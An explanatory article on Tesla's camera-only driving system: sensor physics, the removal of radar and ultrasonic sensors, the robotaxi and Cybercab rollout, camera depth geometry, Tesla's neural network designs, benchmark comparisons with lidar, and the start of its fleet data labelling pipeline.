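# Tesla's camera-only self-driving and its use of lidar as training ground truth

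## The sensors, and how Tesla came to use cameras alone

Tesla is an American maker of electric cars. Its driver-assistance product, FSD (Supervised), short for Full Self-Driving, steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver stays responsible. Since June 2025 Tesla has also run a robotaxi service, which carries paying passengers in automated cars. Both products use only cameras to sense the road. Most other developers of self-driving cars, including Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, combine cameras with radar and lidar. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses.

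Tesla has never fitted lidar to a car it sells, but it has driven a small number of engineering cars with lidar on board. Engineers can use measurements from such cars to train and check the software that interprets camera images, so a car without lidar can run software that was trained with lidar data.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction. It measures direction very precisely. If a lens spreads a 50-degree view over 1,280 pixels, each pixel covers about 0.04 degrees, or 7 centimetres at a distance of 100 metres. Of the sensors discussed here, only the camera can distinguish a red light from a green one or capture the number on a speed sign.

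A single image does not directly record distance. An object's height in the image depends on its real height divided by its distance from the camera, so a 1.8-metre adult 50 metres away looks as tall as a 0.9-metre child 25 metres away. Software has to infer the distance from other clues. Leaf Jiang, head of a start-up that develops camera-based 3D vision, also compares an adult and a child in IEEE Spectrum's July 2021 article *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*. A camera is also a passive sensor, meaning that it emits nothing and depends on existing light. Low sun or oncoming headlights can overwhelm it, as Miller explains in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, an essay on the rivalry between Tesla and Waymo. Dark clothing on an unlit road reflects little light for the camera to record.

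Radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar are active sensors. Each sends out a signal and times the echo. The distance to the object is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of the signal.

Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. It measures speed directly, because the echo's frequency rises when an object is approaching and falls when it is receding (the Doppler effect). It works in the dark and through most rain, fog and dust. It is weak at determining an object's direction. A beam 3 degrees wide is about 5 metres across at 100 metres, which is wider than a traffic lane. Older units also have little or no resolution in height, so they may receive much the same echo from a stopped car as from a sign or bridge above the road. Radar does not register lane paint or traffic lights. Newer high-resolution radars have narrower beams and also measure height.

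Ultrasonic sensors are the small discs in a car's bumpers. They time the echoes of sound pulses, and sound is slow enough to make this easy to do precisely. An echo from a wall one metre away takes about 6 thousandths of a second to return. Carmakers use the sensors for parking and other low-speed work. The sensors can detect that something is near, but they give little information about what it is or exactly where it is along the bumper, and they are no help at motorway distances.

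Lidar works like radar but uses light instead of radio waves, in far narrower beams. Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so an echo from 100 metres away returns after about 670 billionths of a second. Measuring that distance to within 3 centimetres requires timing the echo to within a fifth of a billionth of a second. The sensor repeats the measurement many thousands of times a second in different directions to build a cloud of 3D points. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but fog, spray and heavy rain scatter the pulses. The points also get sparser with distance. Pulses sent out a tenth of a degree apart land 35 centimetres apart at 200 metres, where a pedestrian may reflect only a handful of them. A point cloud has no colour, so it cannot show whether a traffic light is red.

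The figures below are round ones for the kinds of sensor that carmakers fit. Individual models vary a good deal.

| Sensor | Useful range | Precision in distance | Precision in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | up to about 250 m | none directly; software estimates it | a few hundredths of a degree |
| Radar | about 150 to 250 m | a few tenths of a metre | a few degrees |
| Ultrasonic | about 5 to 8 m | a few centimetres | very coarse |
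| Lidar | about 200 m | a few centimetres | about a tenth of a degree |

### Training time, run time and ground truth

The software that turns images into a description of the road is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers. Engineers give the network examples paired with the correct answers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the network's answers are close to those.

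A camera on a car records an image of a delivery van, and the image is paired with a label that gives the correct answer, "van, 32 metres ahead". During training, the network estimates the distance from the image alone. If it estimates 40 metres, the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters so that its next estimate would be closer to 32. After training on many such images from many roads, the network can accurately estimate the distance to vans that weren't in its training data. Training takes place in a data centre, using recorded data. At run time, the finished network is driving a customer's car and must estimate distances from camera images with no labels to correct it.

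The 32 metres is the ground truth, the value that engineers treat as correct. It may be a person's estimate, a computer's calculation from the rest of the video, or a measurement from a lidar on the recording car. Engineers use ground truth to train the network and, with labelled recordings kept out of training, to test it. If the distance is really 35 metres, training will push the network towards the error, and a test against the same labels will not expose it. The customer's car does not need a lidar, because the lidar's measurements are used only for training and testing.

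### Driver assistance and driverless operation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and Levels 2 and 4 are the two that matter for Tesla. At Level 2 the system controls both steering and speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times and step in when needed. At Level 4 the system does all the driving within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city or certain weather. If something goes wrong, it must bring the car to a safe state by itself, so nobody inside has to be ready to take over.

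FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, despite its name. Tesla added "Supervised" only in 2024. Tesla calls the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, an "SAE level 4" vehicle in its *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), written for fire and rescue crews.

Cameras that are good enough for driver assistance may not be good enough for a driverless car. Marc Pollefeys, a computer-vision professor at ETH Zurich, told IEEE Spectrum that it is acceptable for an automatic brake backing up a human driver to miss the occasional pedestrian, whereas a system in full control has a margin of error of fractions of a percent. "Making 10 times fewer mistakes is a gigantic effort," he said. The two kinds of system also have crash records that measure different things. The record of FSD (Supervised), a Level 2 system, reflects both the software and the human driver, because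 no crash is recorded if the car misreads a shadow and the driver brakes in time. A driverless car's record shows how the system performs without a driver to intervene, but it covers far fewer miles, on roads the company chose. The record of robotaxis with an employee on board falls somewhere between the two.

### From the 2016 promise to the Cybercab

Cameras guided self-driving cars before lidar did. Miller recounts that in 1995 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns and his team took a car with forward-facing video cameras on a 1,600-kilometre road journey, 95 percent of it under automatic control. The system had no range sensor and worked out distance by comparing several successive frames, which was too slow when another car cut in sharply.

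DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held races for robot cars from 2004 to 2007. The entrants instead used sensor fusion, which combines measurements from different kinds of sensor into one estimate. Stanford University's Stanley won in 2005 with five lidars, a camera and two radar antennas. Boss, which won for Carnegie Mellon University in 2007, had 11 lidars. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, started in 2009 under Stanley's former team leader and took the same approach.

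Tesla broke with it in stages.

On 19 October 2016, Tesla announced that all the cars it was producing would have "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability", at a level of safety substantially greater than a human driver's, as Fehrenbacher reported in *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech* (2016). Besides eight cameras with a range of up to 250 metres, the hardware included 12 ultrasonic sensors and a forward radar that could work through heavy rain, fog and dust, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tesla now installing self-driving hardware on all new vehicles* (2016). The promise also covered the onboard computer, but Musk has since acknowledged that even cars with Hardware 3, a computer introduced in 2019, may not be capable of driving unsupervised.

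In April 2019, at an event called Autonomy Day, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that "lidar is a fool's errand" and that anyone relying on it was doomed. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, called lidar a crutch, arguing that people drive by sight and that roads are built for it. Tesla's own cars still had radar and ultrasonic sensors then, so the two were objecting to lidar and detailed pre-made maps, not to every sensor besides the camera. Musk also predicted that there would be over a million Teslas with complete self-driving hardware and features by the middle of 2020, which did not happen.

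Tesla stopped fitting radar to Model 3 and Model Y cars built for North America, starting with May 2021 deliveries, Electrek reported at the time. Musk had complained in April that radar and cameras sometimes give conflicting readings. The Model S, the Model X and cars for other markets kept their radar for the moment while Tesla gathered data and refined the technology, according to *Tesla All-In For Computer Vision*, a 2021 news summary. Tesla dropped radar from the Model S and Model X in mid-February 2022, as Nedelea reported in *After Model 3, Y Tesla Removes Radar From Model S, X* (2022).

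Tesla also stopped using radar in some cars already on the road. In a bulletin to its workshops, *Disable Front Radar Sensor* (2023), it explained that 2021 and 2022 Model S cars with software 2022.20.9 or later had switched from radar data to camera data. It told technicians to unplug the radar and cap the cable, which left an unused radar in some cars.

Electrek (2022) reported on 4 October 2022 that Tesla would next remove its ultrasonic sensors. According to Fierce Sensors' *Tesla formally ditches ultrasonics for its vision sensing approach*, Tesla dropped the 12 sensors from the bumpers of new Model 3 and Model Y cars, with the Model S and Model X to follow in 2023. Some driver-assistance features were limited for a time after each removal.

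Tesla began robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025, using Model Y cars. A Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat throughout as a safety monitor, and most of the early riders were influencers friendly to the company, according to Fortune (2025). The size of the fleet was unknown, though Musk had said he wanted only about a dozen cars at first.

Tesla began Robotaxi rides in Austin without a safety monitor in the car on 22 January 2026, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote that only "a few" cars in the fleet would run unsupervised at first and that the share would rise, which Claims Journal (2026) also reported. The Drive reported that cars with safety monitors aboard were accompanying those without.

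Commercial Cybercab service began in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), to examine how Tesla had certified a car without manual controls as meeting federal safety standards, and how far the certification relied on treating some of those standards as inapplicable. The inquiry does not concern the choice of sensors.

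By 19 November the Cybercab had reached Dallas, and Model Y robotaxis were operating in several other cities in Texas and Florida, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. California's rules meant the service still had supervising drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Miami was due to get the Cybercab on 10 December, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Tesla has also started selling the Cybercab to select customers for $29,990, plus $299 a month for automated driving, according to Sinkewicz's *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale* (2026).

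### What the cars carry now

The current Model Y has eight exterior cameras, according to the *Cameras* page of its owner's manual: two at the top of the windscreen, one in each door pillar, one on each front fender, one on the front bumper and one above the rear number plate. A ninth camera faces the cabin. The page lists no radar or ultrasonic sensors. The *Cameras* page for the Cybertruck, Tesla's pickup, also lists eight exterior cameras in a similar arrangement.

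The Cybercab, which Tesla runs without a driver, has cameras in the same eight positions as the Model Y sold to families, according to Alvarez's *Tesla Cybercab Roundup* (2026). Its radar points into the cabin, so its outward view is essentially the same as the Model Y's. The radar is mounted above the dome lights and gauges the size and weight of passengers, mainly so that the airbags deploy correctly. A cabin camera helps track who is in the car, according to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026).

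After removing radar, Tesla began fitting it again to some Model S and Model X cars. In June 2023 InsideEVs reported on a teardown of a new Model X by the hacker known as greentheonly, who had found a Tesla-branded radar inside. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance dates the return of radar on both models to May 2023, with the arrival of Hardware 4, the successor to the Hardware 3 computer. The Model S edition of Tesla's *Cameras* lists both radar and ultrasonic sensors with the words "if equipped", which for radar covers some newer cars as well as older ones.

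Tesla's later statements suggest that InsideEVs was wrong to take the discovery as a sign that radar was coming back for driving. On an October 2023 earnings call, quoted in Teslarati's *Elon Musk clarifies reports of radar in Tesla Model Ys in China*, Musk called the Tesla-designed, high-resolution radar in the Model S and Model X "an experiment". He said it was still unclear whether the radar was useful, and that Tesla had no plans to put it in the Model 3 or Model Y. In December 2024 Tesla withdrew the workshop procedure for replacing the front radar, explaining in *Sensor* (2024) that the radar is "a non-functional part" on Model S cars from 2021 onwards. In August 2025 Musk wrote in a post quoted by Teslarati, "We turned off the radars in Teslas to increase safety."

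Some Model S and Model X cars most likely carry the newer, Tesla-made radar without using it for driving. This is not quite certain, because the workshop note and the 2025 post do not mention that radar by name, and both could refer only to the older one, which Tesla bought from Continental and had already been unplugging.

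## How the car gets distance, speed and free space from camera images

A camera image gives the direction to an object but not its distance. To estimate the distance, software needs either a second view from a different place or some knowledge of the object and the road it stands on.

### The geometry of two views

Suppose two identical cameras sit side by side and point straight ahead, separated by a baseline of B metres. Let f be their focal length in pixels. An object W metres wide at a distance of Z metres then appears fW/Z pixels wide. For an image 1,280 pixels wide, an f of 1,000 gives a view about 65 degrees wide.

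An object Z metres ahead and X metres to the right of the left-hand camera appears fX/Z pixels to the right of the centre of the left image. It is only X − B metres to the right of the other camera, so in that image it appears f(X − B)/Z pixels from the centre. Subtracting one position from the other gives the disparity, d:

d = fB/Z, and so Z = fB/d

Software can match the two images only to a certain precision, so d carries some error, δd. Differentiating Z with respect to d gives a slope of size fB/d², which equals Z²/(fB). The resulting error in distance is therefore

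δZ ≈ Z²δd/(fB)

The error grows with the square of the distance and shrinks with a wider baseline or higher-resolution images. The table assumes that f is 1,000 pixels and that the software matches the two images to within half a pixel.

| Distance | Disparity, B = 1 m | Error, B = 1 m | Disparity, B = 5 cm | Error, B = 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 50 pixels | 0.2 m | 2.5 pixels | 4 m |
| 50 m | 20 pixels | 1.25 m | 1 pixel | 25 m |
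| 100 m | 10 pixels | 5 m | 0.5 pixels | 100 m |

The formula no longer works by the last entry. An object 100 metres away shifts by only half a pixel between cameras 5 centimetres apart, so a half-pixel error could put it at 50 metres or infinitely far away. Tesla's two windscreen cameras sit close together, so the right-hand columns better indicate what they could do as a stereo pair. Beyond a few car lengths, the car has to estimate distance mostly from other cues.

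### What else an image reveals about distance

As the car moves, each camera gets a second view of the scene from a new place. For a camera looking sideways, the baseline (the distance between the two viewpoints) is the whole distance travelled. A car at 90 km/h covers 2.5 metres in a tenth of a second, which is a longer baseline than that of any stereo pair that would fit on its roof.

Most of that advantage disappears when the camera looks forwards. If the car advances T metres, a stationary object X metres to the side of its path and Z metres ahead shifts in the image by roughly fXT/Z² pixels, the same shift that a stereo pair with a baseline of TX/Z would give. At 90 km/h, the car covers 10 metres in 0.4 seconds. Over that distance, a road sign 5 metres to the side and 100 metres ahead gets an effective baseline of 50 centimetres. Debris at the same distance but only half a metre off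 the car's line gets 5 centimetres, and debris exactly on the line gets none, so the cue is weakest for the things the car is about to hit. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's AI chief, ran into the same limit when reconstructing scenes from recorded drives. He explained in a 2025 conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, that cars mostly drive forwards and get little baseline from it.

An object straight ahead still grows in the image. As a car approaches at 90 km/h, the image of a stationary car 1.8 metres wide grows from 18 pixels at 100 metres to 20 pixels at 90 metres. This takes 0.4 seconds, so the rate is 5 pixels a second. Dividing the earlier width by that rate gives 3.6 seconds, the time the approaching car will take to cover the remaining 90 metres. This calculation gives the time to a collision without using the object's size or distance. To turn that time into a distance,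 the software also needs the closing speed, but it has only its own car's speed and not that of the vehicle in front. If both cars are travelling at the same speed, the image of the car in front doesn't change, and the software can't use motion to work out the gap.

Knowing an object's typical size partly fills that gap. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car that is 1.5 metres tall and covers 30 pixels in height is 1,000 × 1.5/30, or 50 metres, away. If the assumed height is 10 percent wrong, the distance is also 10 percent wrong, however far away the car is. That error is large compared with a wide stereo pair's at 20 metres, but tolerable at 200 metres. The method works well for cars and road signs, whose sizes vary little, but badly for unfamiliar objects.

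How far below the horizon an object meets the road also indicates its distance. On a flat road, that gap in the image equals the focal length f times the camera's height, divided by the distance. For a camera 1.4 metres up, the gap is 70 pixels at 20 metres, 28 pixels at 50 and 14 pixels at 100. But roads slope, and cars pitch when they brake. One degree of tilt moves the image by about 17 pixels, which is more than the entire gap at 100 metres.

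A neural network can apply these rules together. It learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each cue in a given scene, and it also picks up regularities nobody wrote down, such as how a lorry's wheels look at different ranges. These learned expectations, or priors, let it estimate distance from a single still image, but they may also make it confidently wrong about something unlike its training data.

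Speed is harder to estimate than distance if the software subtracts one distance estimate from the next. Two estimates a tenth of a second apart, each independently off by a metre, can produce an error of about 14 metres a second, or 50 km/h. Comparing estimates a full second apart cuts the error to a tenth of that, but the speed estimate arrives late, which was the problem with Dickmanns's cars in the 1990s. A network that takes in video can do better because it can use many frames at once to track changes in an object's apparent size, its position and where it touches the road.

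### From single images to one view of the road

Tesla's early networks did not combine information across cameras or across frames. Karpathy described the design's history at a company event in August 2021, and the transcript, *Tesla AI Day 2021* (2021), by Karpathy, Elluswamy and colleagues, is still Tesla's most detailed account of it.

Around 2017, when the cars mostly kept to one lane of a motorway, the network processed one image at a time, measuring 1,280 by 960 pixels, from a single camera. The first layers, called the backbone, turned the pixels into features, which are numbers that summarise edges, textures and shapes at several scales. The next layers combined the scales so that the network could use the wider scene to interpret a small patch. For example, a few ambiguous pixels are more likely to be a car if they lie where the motorway meets the horizon. Several small networks,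 called heads, then used the same features for separate tasks, such as finding cars, traffic lights or lane lines. Tesla called this design a HydraNet. For each car, the network produced a box on the image, with a position, width and height in pixels, and attributes such as the type of vehicle.

Boxes drawn on an image aren't enough to steer a car, as Tesla found with Smart Summon, a feature that drives an empty car through a car park to its owner. The network marked the kerbs in each image, and hand-written C++ code projected the marks onto the ground and stitched them together across cameras. Kerbs that looked right in the images came out badly distorted on the ground, because the projection needs an extremely accurate depth for every pixel. With the road geometry above, moving a kerb at 50 metres by one pixel in the image moves it by 1.8 metres on the road. Large vehicles caused a different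 problem, because one could stretch across five of the eight cameras while no single camera captured enough of it to place it well.

Tesla fed all eight images into one network and trained it to produce a map of the surroundings seen from above. Karpathy's team called this map the vector space; most researchers call it a bird's-eye view. The difficult step is deciding which pixels matter for each square of the map. A fixed projection fails if the road slopes or a lorry blocks the view, so Tesla used a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. For each square, the transformer computes a list of numbers called a query. For each patch of each image, it computes a key, which represents what the patch contains and where it lies, and a value, which encodes the patch's features. Multiplying a square's query by a patch's key gives a score for how relevant that patch is to the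 square. Each square then receives a blend of the values, weighted by these scores. Training adjusts how the network computes the queries, keys and values.

Camera angles differ slightly from car to car, so a layer at the start of the network warps each image to match a standard virtual camera. Karpathy called the difference between the new predictions and the old "night and day". The network was now learning its own projection, but it needed three-dimensional labels to learn from, which people couldn't produce by drawing outlines on photographs.

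### Memory, speed and the comparison with radar

The bird's-eye network still processed each instant separately, so it could not distinguish a parked car from one waiting in traffic. When a passing van hid a car, the car disappeared from the output.

Tesla added a memory that stores recent features together with the car's own speed and acceleration. One store saves a new entry about every 27 milliseconds, which helps with objects that are briefly hidden behind others. A second saves an entry each time the car has travelled a fixed distance, so it can keep lane arrows painted 50 metres back while the car waits at a red light. A memory based only on time would lose those arrows as it filled with entries from a minute of standing still. A video module combines the entries. Karpathy showed a version that keeps a grid of the road surface and updates only the parts near the car and in clear view.

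Tesla tested this design against radar. Karpathy showed a clip with three traces for the same vehicle. Speeds calculated from single-frame distances were poor, while the video network's speed was "basically right on top of the radar signal". Its distances were also much better than the single-frame ones. At a conference that summer, he answered "an unequivocal yes" to the question of whether a network could learn depth and velocity from video as people do, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021).

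The clip shows that a network can, at least sometimes, estimate speed from video about as well as radar. Karpathy didn't give an average error, a breakdown by distance or weather, or a count of how often the network and radar disagreed. The radar was also an older type with poor resolution, so matching it is much easier than matching a lidar.

### Free space and the occupancy network

A system that recognises only a fixed list of things, such as cars, kerbs and lane lines, misses any obstacle that isn't on the list. Elluswamy (2022), in *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote*, described how Tesla dealt with other obstacles, such as walls, trees and rubbish.

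His team had first tried labelling each pixel as drivable or not. Near the horizon a few pixels cover a long stretch of road, so a small error in the image became a large one on the ground. Predicting a depth for every pixel worked no better. When the team turned the depth maps into 3D points, straight walls came out wavy, more so with distance, even though the maps looked convincing as coloured pictures. At the edge of a vehicle, the depth changed gradually from the vehicle to the background, which put points in the empty space between them. Neither method could represent what lay behind an object.

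The occupancy network outputs a 3D grid rather than an image. It divides the space around the car into small boxes called voxels and estimates the probability that each one is occupied. In 2022, its input was video from eight 1.2-megapixel cameras at 36 frames a second. It uses the same query method as the bird's-eye network, but with positions in three dimensions instead of two. It first computes features on a coarse 3D grid and then refines them into smaller voxels. It ran in 10 milliseconds on the car's computer, less than the time between camera frames.

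Elluswamy's best example of why occupancy helps was a pickup truck with a body that looked like a fence. Tesla's moving-object network recognised the truck while it was moving, but stopped classing it as a moving object after it had stood at a traffic light for several minutes. A system that split the world into vehicles and scenery could then have registered it as neither. Occupancy avoids this problem because the truck fills the same space however it is classed. The occupancy network also predicts how each voxel's contents are moving, which Tesla calls occupancy flow. Without this prediction, the car might brake for the vehicle ahead as though it were a wall.

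Free space is whatever the network does not mark as occupied, but the car cannot necessarily drive into a space just because it is empty. A second, very small network used the occupancy output and the car's position, heading and speed to estimate whether the car could still avoid a collision over the next few seconds. It ran in microseconds, whereas a full search of possible manoeuvres could have taken minutes. The 3D output also showed which parts of a junction the car could not see and what was blocking them, so the planning software could move the car forward slowly until the view was clear.

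Elluswamy presented the nearly uniform size of the voxels as an advantage over pixel maps, which are coarse far away. The uniform size helps the planning software by giving it a tidier input, but it adds no information. An object 100 metres away covers the same few pixels whatever the output format, so the network relies more on what it learned in training for the voxels around that object than for those near the bumper. Elluswamy gave no figures for accuracy at any distance.

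A year later, in Elluswamy (2023), in *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote*, he acknowledged another limit, that smoke and flying paper also occupy space, though a car may drive through both. The talk also shows Tesla moving much of its remaining code into networks. A transformer now built lanes piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Elluswamy explained that if a road might have one lane or two, a network that averages will predict one and a half. He said planning the car's path could also be "just one more task" for the network.

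### The end-to-end network

Until version 12 of the driving software, the vision system produced the 3D description, and a separate planner used it to choose manoeuvres. The 2021 planner simulated thousands of candidates in a very short time and chose among them using rules that engineers had written, based on safety, comfort and progress.

Version 12 removed the boundary on city streets. Its release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2024.15.15* (2024), describe "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips" that replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++. The change reached motorway driving only at the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

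Engineers train a perception network to reduce its distance error in metres, but they train an end-to-end network to drive well, judged against what good drivers did or by a reward for avoiding collisions and making progress. If the car should brake equally hard for an obstacle at 48 metres and at 52, nothing in end-to-end training requires the network to distinguish the two distances.

Elluswamy gave Tesla's reasons in a 2025 talk. Human preferences are hard to write down as rules. In one clip, a car crosses into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and a simple pair of rules about puddles and oncoming lanes wouldn't give the right choice in every situation. He also argued that a fixed interface between perception and planning loses information. If the vision system reports a car at 60 metres, the planner may get no indication that it could be at 50. But Tesla's approach creates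 a very hard learning problem. Elluswamy counted about two billion units of input in 30 seconds of video from 5-megapixel cameras, from which the network must produce two numbers, the next steering and acceleration commands. With so much input, the network can easily learn a false connection, such as braking because branches are moving.

The cameras improved over the same period, from 1.2 to 5 megapixels. Version 13, released in December 2024, was the first to use the full resolution of the newer cameras at 36 frames a second, and it halved the delay between light reaching the camera and the car responding, according to the notes in Tessie's *Version 2024.39.15* (2024). The higher resolution roughly doubles the pixels in each direction. With the same field of view, this doubles f and halves every error in the table above, provided the software still matches images to within half a pixel,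 but the error still grows with the square of the distance.

According to Tessie's *Version 2026.15.7* (2026), version 14.2 also put navigation into the network so that it could respond to a blocked road. Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5* (2026) says version 14.3.7 added more reinforcement learning, in which the network improves by trial and reward, and a new vision encoder with stronger "3D geometry understanding". The encoder, the successor to the old backbone, turns images into features. So Tesla was still working on geometry in August 2026, two years after it stopped passing a 3D map to a separate city-street planner.

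The current version, 15, reached its first customers on 21 November 2026, with a wider release planned for December (Faisal, 2026, *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*). The network has grown from about one billion parameters to about ten billion, a figure that the Chinese news report *【网通社快报】特斯拉在美国市场推出FSD v15* (凤凰网, 2026) attributes to Elluswamy. Tesla trained its vision encoder on millions of internet videos and uses the same encoder in its robotaxis and in Optimus, its humanoid robot. Tesla credits the encoder with a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* (Nedelea) points out that Tesla has not said how many miles the previous version drove between critical interventions, or under what conditions. Without that baseline the improvement can't be checked, and the figure would not show how much of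 it came from better distance or speed estimation.

Version 15 also has a new display, Reality View, which shows the car and the street from a virtual camera above. A model with one billion parameters generates the picture as video, according to *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht* (Seyfferth, 2026). A realistic picture is not evidence that the car perceives the street accurately, because a video model can draw a convincing van two metres from its real position.

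### What the 3D outputs are for now

Tesla's network no longer has to produce a 3D map for the car to drive, but it still can. In the 2025 talk, Elluswamy said engineers can prompt the driving model to predict occupancy, vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries, or to explain a decision in words. The car acts only on the control commands, and he called the other outputs auxiliary.

He was more specific in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026), presented at a machine-learning conference in February 2026. He said that the same network produces the 3D reconstruction and issues the controls. Engineers can attach such outputs during training and detach them at run time. Training the network to locate vehicles in space helps it learn which pixels belong to which vehicle, and its features retain that information even when it isn't producing the reconstruction.

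The reconstruction uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a large number of soft coloured blobs in 3D space. The standard method adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the camera images, which can take half an hour, and the result degrades badly when viewed from far outside the original camera positions. Tesla's network produces the blobs directly in a few hundred milliseconds, and the scenes in Elluswamy's clips degrade much less from new angles. The car issues a steering and speed command about every 27 milliseconds, so even this fast version would lag several commands behind.

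The other use of the extra outputs is debugging. Elluswamy (2026) called them "reasoning traces" in a second talk under the same title in June 2026. If a car parks too close to the one beside it, engineers can look at the reconstruction to see whether the network got the geometry wrong, or got it right but steered badly. They can then correct the fault with further training.

He also said that checking the traces lets Tesla "make guarantees" about rare situations. That is too strong, because the 3D output and the steering command share features but have separate final layers. A correct 3D output therefore shows that the network has the information, but not that the steering command depended on it. The older design was cruder, but its planner used only the 3D map, so engineers knew what it had acted on.

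The car also runs copies of the network on two chips, which cross-check each other, and either can take over if the other fails. This protects the car much less against misjudged distances than against chip failures, because both copies were trained on the same data and use images from the same cameras.

### How far cameras trail lidar on public tests

Elluswamy's talks give no benchmark scores for Tesla's networks, so the public comparison between cameras and lidar relies on scores for other networks. Much of it uses nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 drives of 20 seconds each, recorded in Boston and Singapore by cars with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. Competing programs must find the vehicles, pedestrians, cones and other objects around the car and draw a 3D box around each.

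The main measure is mean average precision, or mAP. A detection counts as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre, measured along the ground. The test uses limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, then averages the results over the limits and ten classes of object. A perfect score is 100 percent. The nuScenes detection score, NDS, gives half its weight to mAP and half to errors in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes (such as whether a car is parked) for the objects the program found.

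StreamPETR, a camera-only network published in 2023, reached an mAP of 62.0 percent and an NDS of 67.6. FocalFormer3D, a lidar-only system from the same year, reached 70.5 and 73.9, so the camera network was 8.5 points behind on mAP and 6.3 on NDS. These results are three years old and don't show the size of the gap in late 2026.

The comparison with CenterPoint, an influential lidar system from 2021, shows more clearly where the gap comes from. StreamPETR, a newer and larger camera network, had caught up with it at finding objects and judging their speed. StreamPETR scored slightly above CenterPoint's 60.3 on mAP and 67.3 on NDS, and its speed error was 0.24 metres a second against 0.29. But its average position error was nearly twice as large, at 0.47 metres against 0.26, which fits both the geometry and Karpathy's clip.

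Also using frames recorded after the moment in question narrows the gap. A version of the camera-only network Sparse4D that did this scored 71.9 on NDS in 2023. This method works for recordings processed in a data centre but not for a car driving in real time.

The benchmark's scoring rules help both lidar and camera systems. The benchmark leaves out objects that returned no lidar or radar points, so a lidar system isn't penalised for missing something that only the cameras could see. It also scores cars only out to 50 metres and pedestrians only out to 40, which helps camera systems because their distance error is worst beyond that. A car at motorway speed has to react to things much further away.

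None of these scores converts directly into crashes. Suppose a car at 90 km/h is 100 metres from a stationary lorry and its distance estimate is off by 5 metres. Braking firmly, at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs about 63 metres to stop, so it has room to spare, and the estimate improves as it gets closer. The benchmark would count the 5-metre error as a complete miss even at the loosest limit, plus a false alarm where the program put the lorry, although misplacing the lorry slightly is a far smaller problem for the car than failing to detect it.

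The same reasoning also weakens the case for cameras. An average over thousands of objects gives a parked car across the street as much weight as one about to pull out. Two systems a point apart could differ greatly in how often they miss the one object that matters, and 20-second clips contain few of the situations in which people die. Scores on recorded data also don't measure what happens after the car acts on a mistake. In 2025, Elluswamy said of Tesla's own work that a network's results on recordings "might look amazing" and still not carry over to how the car drives.

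## How video from customers' cars becomes training labels

Tesla needed millions of examples labelled with the 3D position of every kerb, lane line and vehicle to train its bird's-eye network. An outside contractor supplied the early labels, which Karpathy recalled at *Tesla AI Day 2021* were slow to arrive and not very good. Tesla then built its own team of more than 1,000 labellers. At first they drew outlines on single images. Later they marked objects in a 3D reconstruction of the scene, and software projected each mark back into the camera images. Eight cameras running at 36 frames a second record 2,880 images in ten seconds, so a single mark on a kerb could label it in hundreds of them. This was still too slow, so Tesla automated most of the work, a process called auto-labelling.

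Auto-labelling is one step in a loop that Karpathy calls the data engine. Software in a customer's car picks out a moment of interest and sends Tesla a clip of it. Large neural networks in a data centre reconstruct the scene in 3D and label it, and people correct the result. Tesla retrains the car's network with the new examples and runs the new version silently in customers' cars. Engineers use its mistakes to decide what to collect next.

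### Choosing what to upload

Tesla's fleet, meaning all the cars that can send data back, produces far more video than the company could store, and most of it shows uneventful driving. The car's software therefore looks for certain conditions, called triggers, and saves a clip when it finds one. Engineers had written 221 triggers by mid-2021, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* (2021), a summary of a conference talk.

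Some triggers detect inconsistent results, such as between two cameras or between a camera and the radar. Others pick out situations that engineers expect to be hard, such as a tunnel entrance or a car with something on its roof. TechTalks reported that Karpathy was doubtful when an audience member asked whether Tesla could automate writing triggers. A person has to realise that tunnels are a problem before anyone can write a trigger for them.

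A trigger can also be a small network. In a Tesla patent application quoted by Electrek, a classifier uses intermediate results from a neural network in the car to score the moment, and the score helps determine whether the car transmits the data. If the network producing those results is already running, the classifier adds little computation. In an early effort to improve its recognition of difficult stop signs, Tesla collected tens of thousands of new examples from the fleet, according to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*.

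In 2021 a typical clip lasted 45 seconds to a minute. It contained video, GPS positions, motion sensor readings and odometry (the car's record of how far it had travelled). Tesla's own engineering cars uploaded clips too.

### Reconstructing the scene

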